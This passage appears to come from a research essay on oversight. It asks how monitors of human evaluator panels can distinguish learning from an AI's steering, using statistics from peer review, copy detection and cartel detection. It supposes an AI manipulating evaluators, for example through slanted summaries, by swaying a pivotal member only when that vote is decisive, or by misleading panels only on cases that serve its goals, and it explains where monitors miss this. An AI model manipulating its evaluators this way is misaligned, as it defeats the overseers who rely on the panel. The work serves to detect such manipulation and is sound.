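The experiment has only 95 records, so it can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. It also involved no AI and no attempt at manipulation. Still, it shows that ordinary, well-meant discussion can produce convergence that a monitor might mistake for steering or learning.

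In *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) ran a similar test on research funding. They recruited 42 people with experience reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and formed four panels, which judged cancer-research applications from a common pool of 25. On each panel, three members read a given application closely and scored it from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the half of its applications with the best average scores. After each discussion, the three readers announced their final scores, and the other members scored the application privately.

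The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, which is about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

| | Readers, before discussion | Readers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within panels (average) | 0.090 | 0.553 | 0.665 |
| Between panels | 0.231 | 0.095 | −0.052 |

*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a presentation of this research, reports agreement of 0.084 among individual reviewers, 0.665 within panels after discussion and −0.052 between panels. NIH procedure exaggerates this contrast. Members who did not read an application closely are expected to score it within the range announced by its three readers, or to declare that they are outside it. That rule alone raises agreement across the whole panel, so the readers' 0.553 is the fairer figure.

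The fall in between-panel agreement is also doubtful, because the figure before discussion covers all 25 applications and the later figures cover only those that the panels discussed. For the discussed applications alone, between-panel alpha was −0.012 before discussion, so it was close to zero throughout. Dropping the weaker half of the pool also leaves applications of similar quality, which are hard to rank consistently.

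Pier and colleagues found some evidence that the panels' scores moved apart. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the highest and lowest panel average grew from 0.71 to 1.31 points, a change of borderline statistical significance. Whether or not the panels diverged, agreement increased greatly within panels but did not increase between them.

The video recordings show how this can happen. Two panels started with the same average score, 3.0, for an application given the pseudonym Molloy. On one panel, the three readers had all announced a final score of 4 when the chair remarked that the discussion had raised serious concerns and that 4 was a very good score. One reader changed to 5, and the other two immediately did the same. The chair had offered an opinion about what a 4 should mean but no new fact about the application. The readers on the other panel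 ended at 3.0. Panels with more such challenges also changed more scores, although a pattern across four panels is weak evidence.

The reviewers knew that no funding depended on their scores, so real panels might behave differently. An earlier experiment used real applications to the Academy of Finland. According to Pier and colleagues, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that judged the same 65 medical research proposals. Discussion did not make the reviewers' judgments more reliable. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, reports a reliability of about 0.23 for that study.

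A small study suggests the opposite. Kitchenham, Sjoberg and colleagues (2010) asked eight reviewers to assess four software-engineering papers with a nine-question checklist. Reviewers who worked alone agreed poorly, but pairs who discussed the papers gave much more reliable joint assessments. Discussion may well help more when people can look up the answer in the document. However, pooling two people's judgments cancels some of their errors even if they never speak, and four papers are too few to separate that effect from learning.

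### Two committees for the same papers

The largest of these comparisons avoids that problem by comparing the two committees' averages with each other, both before and after discussion. In 2021 NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees reached different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of those papers. About half of the accepted list would have changed if the conference had run the process again.

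For 882 of these papers, the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before the authors' replies and the discussion, and 0.586 afterwards. By the product rule, each committee's correlation with the truth rose from about 0.76 to 0.77. With this many papers, the uncertainty in each correlation is about 0.02, so the gain could be due to chance.

*An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) notes that some authors put much more effort into answering the committee that seemed more likely to accept their paper. This would have made the two committees' final scores differ more, which may have hidden some learning. An oversight experiment could avoid this by giving both panels the same replies from the AI.

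Most organisations have only one panel per case and can't make this comparison. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analysed 24,897 applications for European research grants. Three reviewers scored each application separately and then agreed on a joint score. The joint score correlated at 0.957 with the average of the separate scores, so on most applications the reviewers can't have learned much from the meeting or been misled much by it. In 368 cases, or 1.5%, the joint score differed from the average by at least 10 points out of 100. A second panel would have been most useful in these cases, because one panel's scores can't show whether the change was an improvement.

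Discussion has larger effects in grant review. According to *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, reviewers' scores generally move closer together after discussion, and some studies estimate that discussion moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. An AI trying to change a panel's decisions could therefore have a serious effect without producing an unusual number of reversals.

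### How much agreement can arise without new information?

In the experiments with real people, discussion may have led to both learning and conformity. Arbuzov and colleagues used a simulation to study the effect of conformity alone. Their data come from ICLR, where reviewers first rate a paper independently. Its authors then reply, the reviewers discuss the paper, and any reviewer may change their own rating.

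The authors are in a similar position to an AI that answers questions about its own software. They want a particular verdict, and every reviewer can read their arguments. Among papers that reached a decision in 2025, reviewers raised 30% of the ratings and lowered 1.5%. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33. Ratings that started well below the others were the most likely to rise.

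Arbuzov and colleagues replayed these changes on invented papers:

1. They generated 40,000 papers, each with a known quality, and gave them first-round ratings with about as much noise as the real ones. A paper "belonged" on the accepted list if its quality was in the top 32%, which is close to ICLR's real acceptance rate.
2. For each simulated rating, they looked up real ratings that had started at the same value and at a similar distance from the other reviewers' average. They picked one at random and copied its final value.
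3. They selected the top 32% of papers by average rating, once with the original ratings and once with the changed ones, and counted how many of the selected papers belonged.

The changes depended only on the scores, so they could not bring in any new information about a paper.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two reviews, in the replay | 0.17 to 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Correlation between two reviews, in reality | 0.17 to 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.33 |
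| Selected papers that belonged, in the replay | 62.8% to 59.6% | 61.3% to 57.7% |
| Papers brought onto the list that belonged | 32.1% | 32.5% |
| Papers pushed off the list that belonged | 49.2% | 49.5% |

Agreement rose by more than half, but the selection got worse. The papers that the changes added to the list belonged there about as often as randomly chosen papers would have.

Suppose, for example, that paper X receives ratings of 8, 8 and 3, an average of 6.3, and paper Y receives 8, 6 and 6, an average of 6.7. If the reviewer who gave X a 3 raises it to 6 to be closer to the others, X's average rises to 7.3, above Y's. If only one more paper can be accepted, it will now be X instead of Y. X's reviewers agree more closely than before, but the 3 was evidence against X, and nobody has refuted it.

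The replay does not show that discussion at ICLR is harmful. In the simulation, averaging the original ratings was already close to the best way to use them, so changes that added no information could hardly have improved the list. The size of the rise in agreement is more useful, because alignment alone could account for about three fifths of the actual gain at ICLR. A monitor therefore can't treat a gain of that size as a sign of learning.

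The replay also does not show that alignment caused three fifths of the gain, because a reviewer who had misread a paper and was corrected by its authors would also move towards the other reviewers. The remaining two fifths could come from learning, or from reviewers adjusting their ratings to match a decision they expected. Nearly all the gain was on papers that ICLR later accepted, and the records do not show whether the higher ratings led to the acceptances or followed them.

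The public scores also don't show how often a real reply corrected a mistake or led to a better paper. Authors argue only in favour of their papers, so even a reviewer who changes their mind for good reasons will usually raise the rating. Similarly, an AI that honestly defends sound software will usually move evaluators towards the verdict it favours. A series of changes in that direction is a reason to look more closely, but honest persuasion would produce it too.

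### How a panel can get worse while its members get better

A monitor who knows the right answers can measure learning directly, but must measure it for the panel as well as its members. Suppose four evaluators each give a piece of software a safety score from 0 to 100, and it passes if their average is at least 70. The correct score is 60, so the software should fail. The evaluators score it once before and once after talking to the AI.

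| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The four estimates | 40, 50, 70, 90 | 70, 72, 74, 76 |
| Panel average | 62.5 | 73 |
| Average squared error of the members | 375 | 174 |
| Variance of the estimates | 368.75 | 5 |
| Squared error of the panel average | 6.25 | 169 |

The members' average squared error has fallen by more than half, and they now agree almost perfectly. But the panel's own squared error is 27 times as large, and the panel passes software that it would previously have rejected.

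An identity connects the last three rows. Write *x* for a member's estimate, *m* for the panel's average and *T* for the truth. Each member's error has two parts:

x − T = (x − m) + (m − T)

Squaring both sides gives the square of each part plus a cross term, 2(x − m)(m − T). Averaged over the members, the cross term disappears, because deviations from an average always sum to zero. The average of (x − m)² is the variance of the estimates. Therefore:

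(m − T)² = average of (x − T)² − variance of the estimates

The panel's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. When members converge, the panel improves only if their average squared error falls by more than the variance does. Here the average squared error fell by 201 and the variance by 363.75, so the panel's squared error rose by 162.75. Before the conversation, two members' estimates were too low and two were too high, so their errors largely cancelled, but afterwards all four were too high.

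The identity doesn't show that disagreement is good in itself, because evaluators can also converge on the right answer. If the conversation had instead led them to 58, 59, 61 and 62, the variance would be only 2.5, even lower than in the misled panel, and the panel's average would be exactly right. A monitor therefore can't tell from the variance alone whether the evaluators have learned or been misled.

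A monitor needs to know the truth to calculate the members' error, and in most cases it doesn't. A second panel can partly substitute for the truth. If two panels' averages are equally accurate, and their errors are independent and zero on average, then half the average squared gap between them over many cases is an estimate of each panel's average squared error. The gap shrinks if discussion makes the panels more accurate, but stays as wide or grows if discussion only makes each panel more unanimous.

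### When the same AI reaches every panel

When a monitor subtracts one panel's average score from another's, any error the two panels share cancels out. Suppose three separate panels read the same slanted summary and give the software average scores of 72, 73 and 74, all about 13 points too high. Members agree within each panel, and agreement between the panels has risen just as it would if everyone had learned.

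Something similar happened in the annotation experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, although nobody meant GPT-4's suggested labels to mislead. Majorities of annotators adopted most of these labels in every format, so a monitor who compared only the assisted groups would have found that they agreed closely.

Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in the replay. They define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers have in common, so a mistake that all reviewers make would count as part of the paper's quality.

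The test therefore needs some panels that judge the same cases without input from the AI. If these panels give the software an average score of 61 and the panels exposed to the AI's input give it 73, that input has changed the verdict, even if the exposed panels agree closely with each other. The table shows the pattern to expect from each cause, assuming the monitor assigns evaluators to panels at random.

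| Cause | Agreement within exposed panels | Agreement between exposed panels | Systematic gap between exposed and AI-free panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members conform to one another | rises | stays about the same | none |
| The AI steers one panel | rises in that panel | falls, as that panel moves away | only for that panel |
| The AI steers every panel the same way | rises | rises | yes |
| The AI gives every panel accurate new evidence | rises | rises | yes |

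The bottom two rows are identical. Comparison with AI-free panels can show that the AI changed the verdicts, but not whether it improved them. The AI may have correctly explained that a suspicious-looking function is harmless, which the AI-free panels had no way of knowing. To tell steering from learning, the monitor still needs some cases with known answers, or must independently check the AI's factual claims and then give them to an AI-free panel. If the checked facts move that panel to the same verdict, the AI's evidence probably persuaded the AI-assisted panels. If they don't, something else in the AI's input persuaded those panels.

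Correlations also cannot reveal a constant shift in scores. If an AI raised every panel's score by 10 points on every case, all the correlations would stay the same, so the NeurIPS comparison, which used correlations, would not have detected the change. A monitor should therefore also compare average scores and, above all, the share of cases that exposed and AI-free panels accept.

Keeping a panel free of the AI's influence may be difficult. Gusev found that even ICLR reviews with no detectable trace of AI had come to raise more of the same criticisms, possibly because some of those reviewers had used AI in ways that left no mark on the text. Switching the comparison panel to another company's assistant may not help much either. In the annotation experiment, the labels from GPT-4 and Meta's Llama matched each other better than either set matched the labels of unaided people, so panels that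 relied on different models could still make the same mistakes.

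## Can correlated verdicts reveal a shared influence?

When there is no AI-free panel for comparison, a monitor can still check which evaluators misjudge the same cases. If two evaluators both accept the same dangerous software more often than independent evaluators would, something has probably influenced them both. To test for this, the monitor has to know how often independent evaluators would make the same mistake.

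Overseers who work independently still agree often, because they see the same cases. For example, suppose two overseers, A and B, review 1,000 pieces of software, half safe and half dangerous. Each works alone, without an AI, and judges 80% of each kind correctly. They are both right on 64% of cases and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. The correlation between their verdicts is 0.36 because both tend to accept safe software and reject dangerous software. The correlation is zero when calculated within only the safe cases or only the dangerous ones.

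Difficulty has a similar effect. Suppose A and B are each right on 95% of the easier half of the cases and 65% of the harder half. Each still averages 80%, but they are both wrong on 6.25% of cases instead of 4%, because their errors cluster on the hard ones. Within each half, their errors are still independent.

Statisticians often start from a model in which verdicts are independent once the true answer and the difficulty of the case are fixed. One such model, GLAD, described in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), sets the chance of a correct label at 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the annotator's ability and β is higher for easier cases. When β is zero, every annotator is guessing. When β is above zero, abler annotators are more likely to be correct. The residual correlation is the correlation between verdicts that such a model doesn't explain.

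### What copying does to a pair of evaluators

Now A and B can see the AI's verdict. Each copies it on a random half of the cases, chosen separately for A and B, and judges the rest for themselves. The AI is also right on 80% of cases, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. A and B are still right 80% of the time, but they agree on 76% of cases instead of 68%, and they are both wrong on 8% instead of 4%.

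The table splits the 1,000 cases by whether the AI was right. The last column gives the number of shared errors expected from two independent people with the same error rates.

| | Cases | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 800 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| AI wrong | 200 | 120 | 120 | 72 | 72 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 200 | 200 | 80 | 40 |

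Over all cases, A and B share twice as many errors as they would if they erred independently. But within each of the first two rows, they share exactly as many as independent people would, so the AI's answer accounts for the whole excess. If A and B had instead got their errors from the same outdated manual, splitting the cases by the AI's answer would not have removed the correlation, unless the manual and the AI were wrong about the same software.

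Copying in this way also makes the panel's majority verdict less accurate. If all five evaluators do it, the majority's accuracy falls from 94% to 86%, even though each evaluator is still right 80% of the time.

### Why shared errors tell more than shared successes

Copying raises the share of cases that A and B both get right only from 64% to 68%, but it doubles the share they both get wrong. Each shared error therefore doubles the odds that they are copying. Each shared success raises those odds by only about 6%, and each disagreement lowers them by a quarter. If the monitor knows all the right answers, a typical run of 100 cases with copying raises the odds about sixteenfold.

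Examiners use similar reasoning to catch students who copy from a neighbour. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) compares indices that start from the chance that an honest student would give the same answer as the neighbour on each question. The sum of those chances is the expected number of matches, and the index measures how many standard deviations the actual number is above it. A match on a rare wrong answer adds almost a full point to the excess, whereas a match on a popular answer adds little because it was likely anyway.

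Romero and colleagues proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, no test is better at catching copiers than one that flags an unusually high number of matching answers. The proof assumes the examiner knows each student's chances of picking each answer, but in practice these have to be estimated with a model. In simulations based on twelve national exams in Colombia, the best test used a model in which those chances depend on the student's ability and the question.

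One version of the index treats the suspected source's answers as fixed, which suits a panel that may be copying an AI. Over 100 cases, an independent C would match the AI's verdict on about 68, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If C copied the AI half the time, it would match on about 84, more than three standard deviations higher. Two evaluators who each copied the AI half the time would match each other on about 76, less than two standard deviations above 68. A monitor that has the AI's verdicts should therefore compare each evaluator with the AI as well as with colleagues.

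Romero and colleagues point out that students with similar schooling give similar answers without copying, and that a flag is never conclusive. The Colombian authorities look for exam rooms with many flags and make everyone in them retake the exam under closer supervision. More comparisons also make a false alarm more likely. Five evaluators form ten pairs. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 40% chance of flagging at least one innocent pair.

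Computer scientists use shared errors to find websites that copy data from one another. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which two unreliable sources both list "Atlantic" as the capital of New Jersey. Assuming 50 equally likely wrong answers and a copier that copies 80% of entries, this shared mistake is about 49 times as likely under copying as under independence. A correct capital shared by two accurate sources is only about 1% more likely under copying. Over five states, the two unreliable sources share three wrong answers and one right one, which lowers the probability that they are independent to 0.00004. For two accurate sources that share four right answers, the probability is 0.79.

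The same mistake in two evaluators' reasons is much stronger evidence of a shared influence than the same wrong yes-or-no verdict, because there are many possible wrong reasons but only one wrong verdict. For example, if both evaluators accept a dangerous program because of the same safety check, and the code does not contain that check, coincidence is an unlikely explanation.

Shared errors also become rare when the source is accurate, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes. Suppose the AI in the software example is right on 98% of cases. By copying it half the time, A and B raise their accuracy to 89%. Two independent people with that accuracy would share about 12 errors in 1,000 cases, and A and B would share 17, a difference that chance could easily produce. An AI that is nearly always right, and misleads evaluators only on the few cases that affect its goals, would leave very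 few shared errors.

### Correlated errors without copying

A real panel's errors may also be correlated before any AI influences it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured such correlation among AI judges. Nine models from seven companies decided whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators for each pair as correct.

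All nine models were wrong on 51 sentence pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. To check whether the difficulty of the pairs explained this correlation, Kohli sorted them into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. Shuffling keeps each model's error rate and the effect of difficulty but removes any other link between the models. In 10,000 shuffles, the correlation averaged 0.06 and never reached 0.39.

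A formula from survey statistics converts the correlation into an effective number of votes. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation *r*, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The nine models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In the copying example, the correlation between errors is 0.25, so five evaluators who each copied half the time would be equivalent to 2.5 independent ones.

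None of Kohli's models saw another's answers, and nobody manipulated them. Their shared errors more likely came from similar training. Human evaluators with the same training could also share errors, so a monitor needs a baseline for the panel's residual correlation before it can flag a later value as suspicious.

The adjustment for difficulty is uncertain too. Kohli compared the accuracy of the models' majority vote with the accuracy independent judges would have achieved, and found a gap of 22 percentage points. Difficulty explained 6.8% of that gap when cases were split into three difficulty groups, and 13.5% when they were split into ten. Human disagreement may also be a poor guide to what is hard for an AI model. A monitor that measures difficulty badly will mistake some ordinary hard cases for a shared influence.

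### Holding the AI's answer fixed

To count shared errors, the monitor has to know the right answers. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that doesn't need them. The score is meant to identify online workers who are paid for their own judgments but submit an LLM's. Older methods reward workers for agreeing with their peers, so when many workers copy the same model, those methods reward the copying.

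For questions with two possible answers, the method works like this:

1. The organisation that set the questions gets an LLM to answer them too.
2. It compares a worker's answer to one question with another worker's answer to the same question. If they agree, the first worker gains a point.
3. It picks a different question to which the LLM gave the same answer, and compares the first worker's original answer with the second worker's answer to this new question. If they agree, the first worker loses a point.
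4. It repeats this many times and averages the points.

A worker who only copies the LLM gives the same verdict on any two questions with the same LLM answer, so the gains and losses cancel. A worker who has thought about the questions will agree with a careful colleague more often on the same question than on different ones.

The software example shows the effect. Here the other worker is an independent evaluator who is right 80% of the time.

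| Evaluator | Agreement on the same case | Agreement on different cases with the same AI verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 68% | 56.5% | 0.115 |
| Copies the AI half the time | 68% | 62.2% | 0.058 |
| Always copies the AI | 68% | 68% | 0 |

If the method were not restricted to cases with the same AI verdict, two evaluators who always copied the AI would score 0.5 and two independent evaluators would score 0.18, so the method would rank the copiers first.

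The calculation assumes that the monitor has the exact answers the evaluators copied. In practice, an LLM may answer differently each time, and a worker may have used another model. Zhang and colleagues prove that the score protects against every kind of cheating if the organisation's LLM answers capture nearly everything that the workers' LLM answers have in common with each other and with the truth. For simple copying, a weaker condition is enough: after adjusting for the organisation's LLM answers, two honest workers must still have more in common than two copiers do, or than a copier and an honest worker do.

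They tested these conditions on answers from five LLMs and on two sets of human judgments, one about offensive comments and one comparing pairs of AI answers. The strong condition generally failed, because even two separate runs of the same model shared information that a third run did not capture. The weaker condition generally held when the organisation used the same model as the copiers.

To measure detection, Zhang and colleagues assumed the real workers were honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheaters. Up to a fifth of the workers copied GPT-4, up to a fifth answered at random, and up to a fifth mostly gave the most common answer. Each figure below is the average probability that an honest worker scores higher than a cheater, with the 10th percentile across trials in brackets. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

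| Task | Simple agreement with peers | Same score without the LLM's answers | Zhang and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive comments | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic comments | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Comparing AI answers | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

Using the LLM's answers made little difference on the three comment tasks but a large difference on comparing AI answers, the task most like overseeing an AI. The older methods sometimes did worse than chance on that task. But the cheaters were simulated, and they copied only to save effort.

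The method is less reliable against people who combine the AI's answer with their own. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a worker who thinks about the question, looks at the LLM's answer, and reports "yes" if either answer is yes. If the workers' LLM answers share anything that the organisation's answers miss, two workers can in some situations earn more by combining answers than by being honest. They consider this unrealistic for lazy workers because it saves no effort. But an evaluator persuaded by an AI has often done something very similar, by reading the code and the AI's argument and forming a verdict from both.

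Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting every kind of cheating may require checking many answers against the truth. They also warn that the score could reward the wrong people if LLMs become much better than humans at the task. Suppose C accepts the AI's correct explanation of a suspicious function. C's verdict now matches the AI's, so C's score may fall just as it would have if C had pasted in the AI's answer. A low score means the evaluator added little to the AI's answer, which can happen because the evaluator was lazy, was manipulated or learned something from the AI.

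### What cartel detection adds

Economists who look for bid-rigging face a similar problem. In a procurement auction, firms submit sealed bids and the lowest wins the contract. Honest bids rise and fall together because some jobs cost more than others, just as honest verdicts agree because some software is safer. Firms in a cartel decide in advance who will win, and the others submit high "cover" bids to make the auction look competitive.

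Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, tested for collusion in auctions for highway repairs in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They predicted each bid from the features of the contract, the firm's distance from the site, its spare capacity and similar factors. For each pair of firms that had bid against each other at least four times, they correlated the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted bids. If firms compete honestly and the prediction includes every cost they all know about, the residuals should be uncorrelated.

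Four of the 23 pairs failed at the 5% level, when chance would produce about one failure. Only one of the four pairs, firms 2 and 4, regularly bid in the same auctions. Their residuals had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 shared auctions. The negative sign fits cover bidding, in which one firm bids high when the other bids low. A second test checked whether firms respond in the same way to their own and their rivals' circumstances, and firms 2 and 5 failed it. Courts had punished the owners of both firms for rigging bids together in the 1980s.

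Bajari and Ye nevertheless treated the two pairs only as candidates for investigation. When they asked industry experts what profit margins were realistic, the answers fitted competition far better than collusion by either pair. Many more pairs had failed at first, but contractors explained that familiarity with a state's regulations affects costs. After Bajari and Ye added a measure of each firm's experience in the state, most bidding looked competitive. A monitor could similarly suspect manipulation wrongly if, for example, two evaluators had both worked with the programming language in some of the cases and nobody had recorded it.

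Passing the test does not rule out manipulation either. If every firm in a cartel adds 10% to its honest bid, the residuals look the same as they would under competition. An AI could influence a panel in a similarly uniform way. Suppose it recommends "accept" on every case, and each evaluator independently follows it on a random half of them. On dangerous software, each evaluator's error rate rises from 20% to 60%, but the errors remain independent, so a test of residual correlation among dangerous cases finds nothing. However, a monitor that knew the right answers would immediately see that wrongful acceptances had tripled.

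*Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels* (Imhof, 2017) applied Bajari and Ye's tests to a known cartel. From 1999 to 2005, all the road-building firms in the Swiss canton of Ticino met every week to divide up contracts, and they rigged every one. The test of residual correlation should have flagged all 133 pairs of firms, but it flagged only 15 (11%). After the cartel collapsed, it flagged 7 of 47 pairs (15%).

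Firms 9 and 15 show why it failed. Across the 62 contracts both bid on, the correlation between their residuals was effectively zero (−0.06) because two opposite patterns cancelled out. On 50 of those contracts, both firms were covering for a third, and the correlation was 0.35. On the other 12, one was the chosen winner and the other was covering for it, and the correlation was −0.89.

When Imhof kept only the contracts that one firm in the pair had won, the test flagged 24 of 35 pairs, or 69%. Some of this improvement probably comes from the selection itself. The winner's bid is always lower than the other firm's in these auctions, which pushes the correlation below zero even among honest competitors. Running the same test on honest auctions would show how many false alarms the selection causes.

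Correlations on a panel could cancel too. If the AI needs only one more vote, it might try to sway C in some cases and D in others. C and D would then tend to be wrong on different cases, which would push their correlation below zero. A slanted summary that both had read would push it up. A monitor should therefore take negative residual correlations as seriously as positive ones, and calculate correlations separately for different kinds of case, such as those in which the AI messaged members privately.

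The firms in both studies were human organisations, and the Ticino cartel was hiding what it did. The test failed in Ticino even though every firm was colluding on every contract, so it is hard to be confident that it would work on a panel that an AI was steering.

### When the truth comes from the verdicts themselves

Most calculations in this section assume that the monitor knows which verdicts were wrong. When it doesn't, it may try to estimate the truth from the verdicts. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the classic method for doing this, to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the correct entry.

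Their algorithm starts with a guess at the right answers, such as the majority verdicts. It uses these to estimate how often each evaluator makes each kind of mistake, then works out the answers again, giving more weight to evaluators who seem reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) describes the approach as "a popularity contest for labels", since it rates evaluators as reliable when they agree with their peers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains that the approach depends on evaluators' responses being independent once the true answer is fixed, an assumption that fails when evaluators are steered through a shared summary.

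Suppose A, B, C and D read a slanted summary and accept a dangerous program, while E ignores the summary and rejects it. If the algorithm currently rates all five as 80% accurate and treats safe and dangerous software as equally common, each vote to accept multiplies the odds of safety by four and E's vote divides them by four. The odds are then 64 to 1, so the algorithm gives the program a 98% chance of being safe. In the next step, it treats E's correct verdict as almost certainly wrong. If this happens often, E's rating falls and E's vote counts for less. The four misled evaluators look more reliable than they are, and the algorithm's estimate of the truth includes their shared error.

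Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, measured how badly this kind of detection can fail. They simulated four medical tests for a disease. Tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same patients, while the results of tests 3 and 4 were related only through the disease. The researchers then fitted a model that assumes all four tests are independent given disease status, and calculated each pair's residual correlation, which is the observed correlation minus the predicted one.

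Across 504 combinations of settings, with 1,000 simulated data sets for each, the residual correlations correctly identified tests 1 and 2 as the correlated pair only 12% of the time. In 65% of cases, they wrongly identified tests 3 and 4. The model treated the agreement between tests 1 and 2 as evidence of the truth and overestimated their ability to detect the disease, which made the agreement between tests 3 and 4 look unusual. A monitor using this method on a panel could clear the evaluators who had copied the AI and accuse the two who had not. The method worked better when the independent tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones.

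Newer models allow some pairs of tests or evaluators to be correlated. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tests such models in simulations. They did much better than models that assume independence when the researchers specified the right pairs in advance. When the model had to find the pairs, it did reasonably well if the tests were correlated only among patients with the disease, but often failed to reach a stable answer in more complicated situations. A monitor can specify the pairs from its record of which evaluators read the AI's summary. But if the summary misled every evaluator in the same way, none of these models help, and the monitor needs cases with known answers.

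Even when we know the correct verdict in every case, the correlation between the evaluators' errors does not show what kind of influence they shared. In the example with 1,000 pieces of software and evaluators who copy the AI half the time, one AI might be wrong about 100 safe programs and 100 dangerous ones. Another might be right about all the safe programs but recommend accepting 200 of the dangerous ones. Both are right 80% of the time. With either AI, A and B agree on 76% of cases and share 80 errors, and the overall correlation between their errors is 0.25.

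The shared errors differ in direction. With the first AI, A and B both accept 40 dangerous programs and both reject 40 safe ones. With the second, they both accept 75 dangerous programs and both reject 5 safe ones. This imbalance shows that the influence favours the AI, which the correlation alone cannot show. It does not prove deception, because an AI that honestly overrates its own work would produce the same imbalance.

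## Can a shift be traced to particular members?

Shared errors can show that something has influenced a panel without showing where the influence entered. An AI that wins over one member may influence the others through that person, including those who never deal with the AI. To look for such a person, a monitor can check whose votes affected the outcome and whose verdicts shifted first.

The table is an invented record of six cases. The five evaluators first judge each piece of software blind, then see one another's verdicts and may change their own. The panel accepts software that wins more than half the votes.

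| Case | A | B | C | D | E | First vote (accept–reject) | Who switched to "accept", in order | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | reject | reject | reject | accept | accept | 2–3 | C, then A | 4–1 |
| 2 | accept | reject | reject | reject | accept | 2–3 | C, then D | 4–1 |
| 3 | accept | accept | reject | reject | reject | 2–3 | C, then E | 4–1 |
| 4 | accept | accept | accept | accept | accept | 5–0 | nobody | 5–0 |
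| 5 | reject | reject | accept | reject | reject | 1–4 | nobody | 1–4 |
| 6 | accept | accept | reject | accept | reject | 3–2 | nobody | 3–2 |

### Whose vote mattered, and who moved first

Leave-one-out influence is the number of decisions that change when the monitor deletes one member's verdicts and counts again. Deleting C's final votes changes nothing, because cases 1 to 3 still pass by three votes to one. Deleting A's turns case 6 into a 2–2 tie, which is not a majority, so A has an influence of one, as do B and D. If members give scores instead of votes, the monitor can measure how far the average moves. On a panel of five, deleting C's score moves it by a fifth of the gap between that score and the average of the other four.

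C looks unimportant on this measure, although C was the first to switch in every case that discussion reversed. The measure removes C's vote but keeps any effect C had on the other votes. If A, D and E switched because of C, the panel would not have accepted the software in cases 1 to 3 without C. If they switched for their own reasons, the panel would have accepted it anyway. C may therefore have changed anywhere from none to three of the six decisions, and the votes alone aren't enough to narrow that range.

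A member's pivotality is the share of cases in which the other four members split two against two. On the first votes, B, C and D are each pivotal in three cases, A in two and E in one. On the final votes, C is never pivotal, because a colleague has moved to C's side each time. A monitor should therefore calculate pivotality from the blind first votes.

C's total is no higher than B's or D's, but the timing of C's switches stands out. C initially voted to reject in cases 1, 2, 3 and 6, and switched only in the three where that vote was decisive. With four cases, this could easily be a coincidence. A longer record might have 40 cases in which C initially voted to reject, with that vote decisive in 20. If C switched in 12 of those 20 but only 3 of the others, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 4 times in 1,000.

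An AI that manipulated C only when it needed C's vote would produce this pattern. But an honest panel might too, because votes are often close when software is hard to judge, and hard cases give people the most reason to reconsider. The monitor should check whether C's colleagues do the same. B, like C, held a decisive vote against acceptance in cases 1 and 2, but B never switched.

Lead-lag measures use the times of the changes. The simplest counts which of two members switched first in each case where both switched. C went first in all three such cases, which would happen one time in eight if the order were random. Ten out of ten would happen about one time in a thousand. A fuller version compares how often D switches in the hour after C switches with how often D switches at other times, then repeats the comparison with C and D reversed.

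### Why moving first does not prove influence

C may read faster than the others. If C and D both change their minds after studying the same test results, C in the morning and D in the afternoon, C will change first every time without affecting D.

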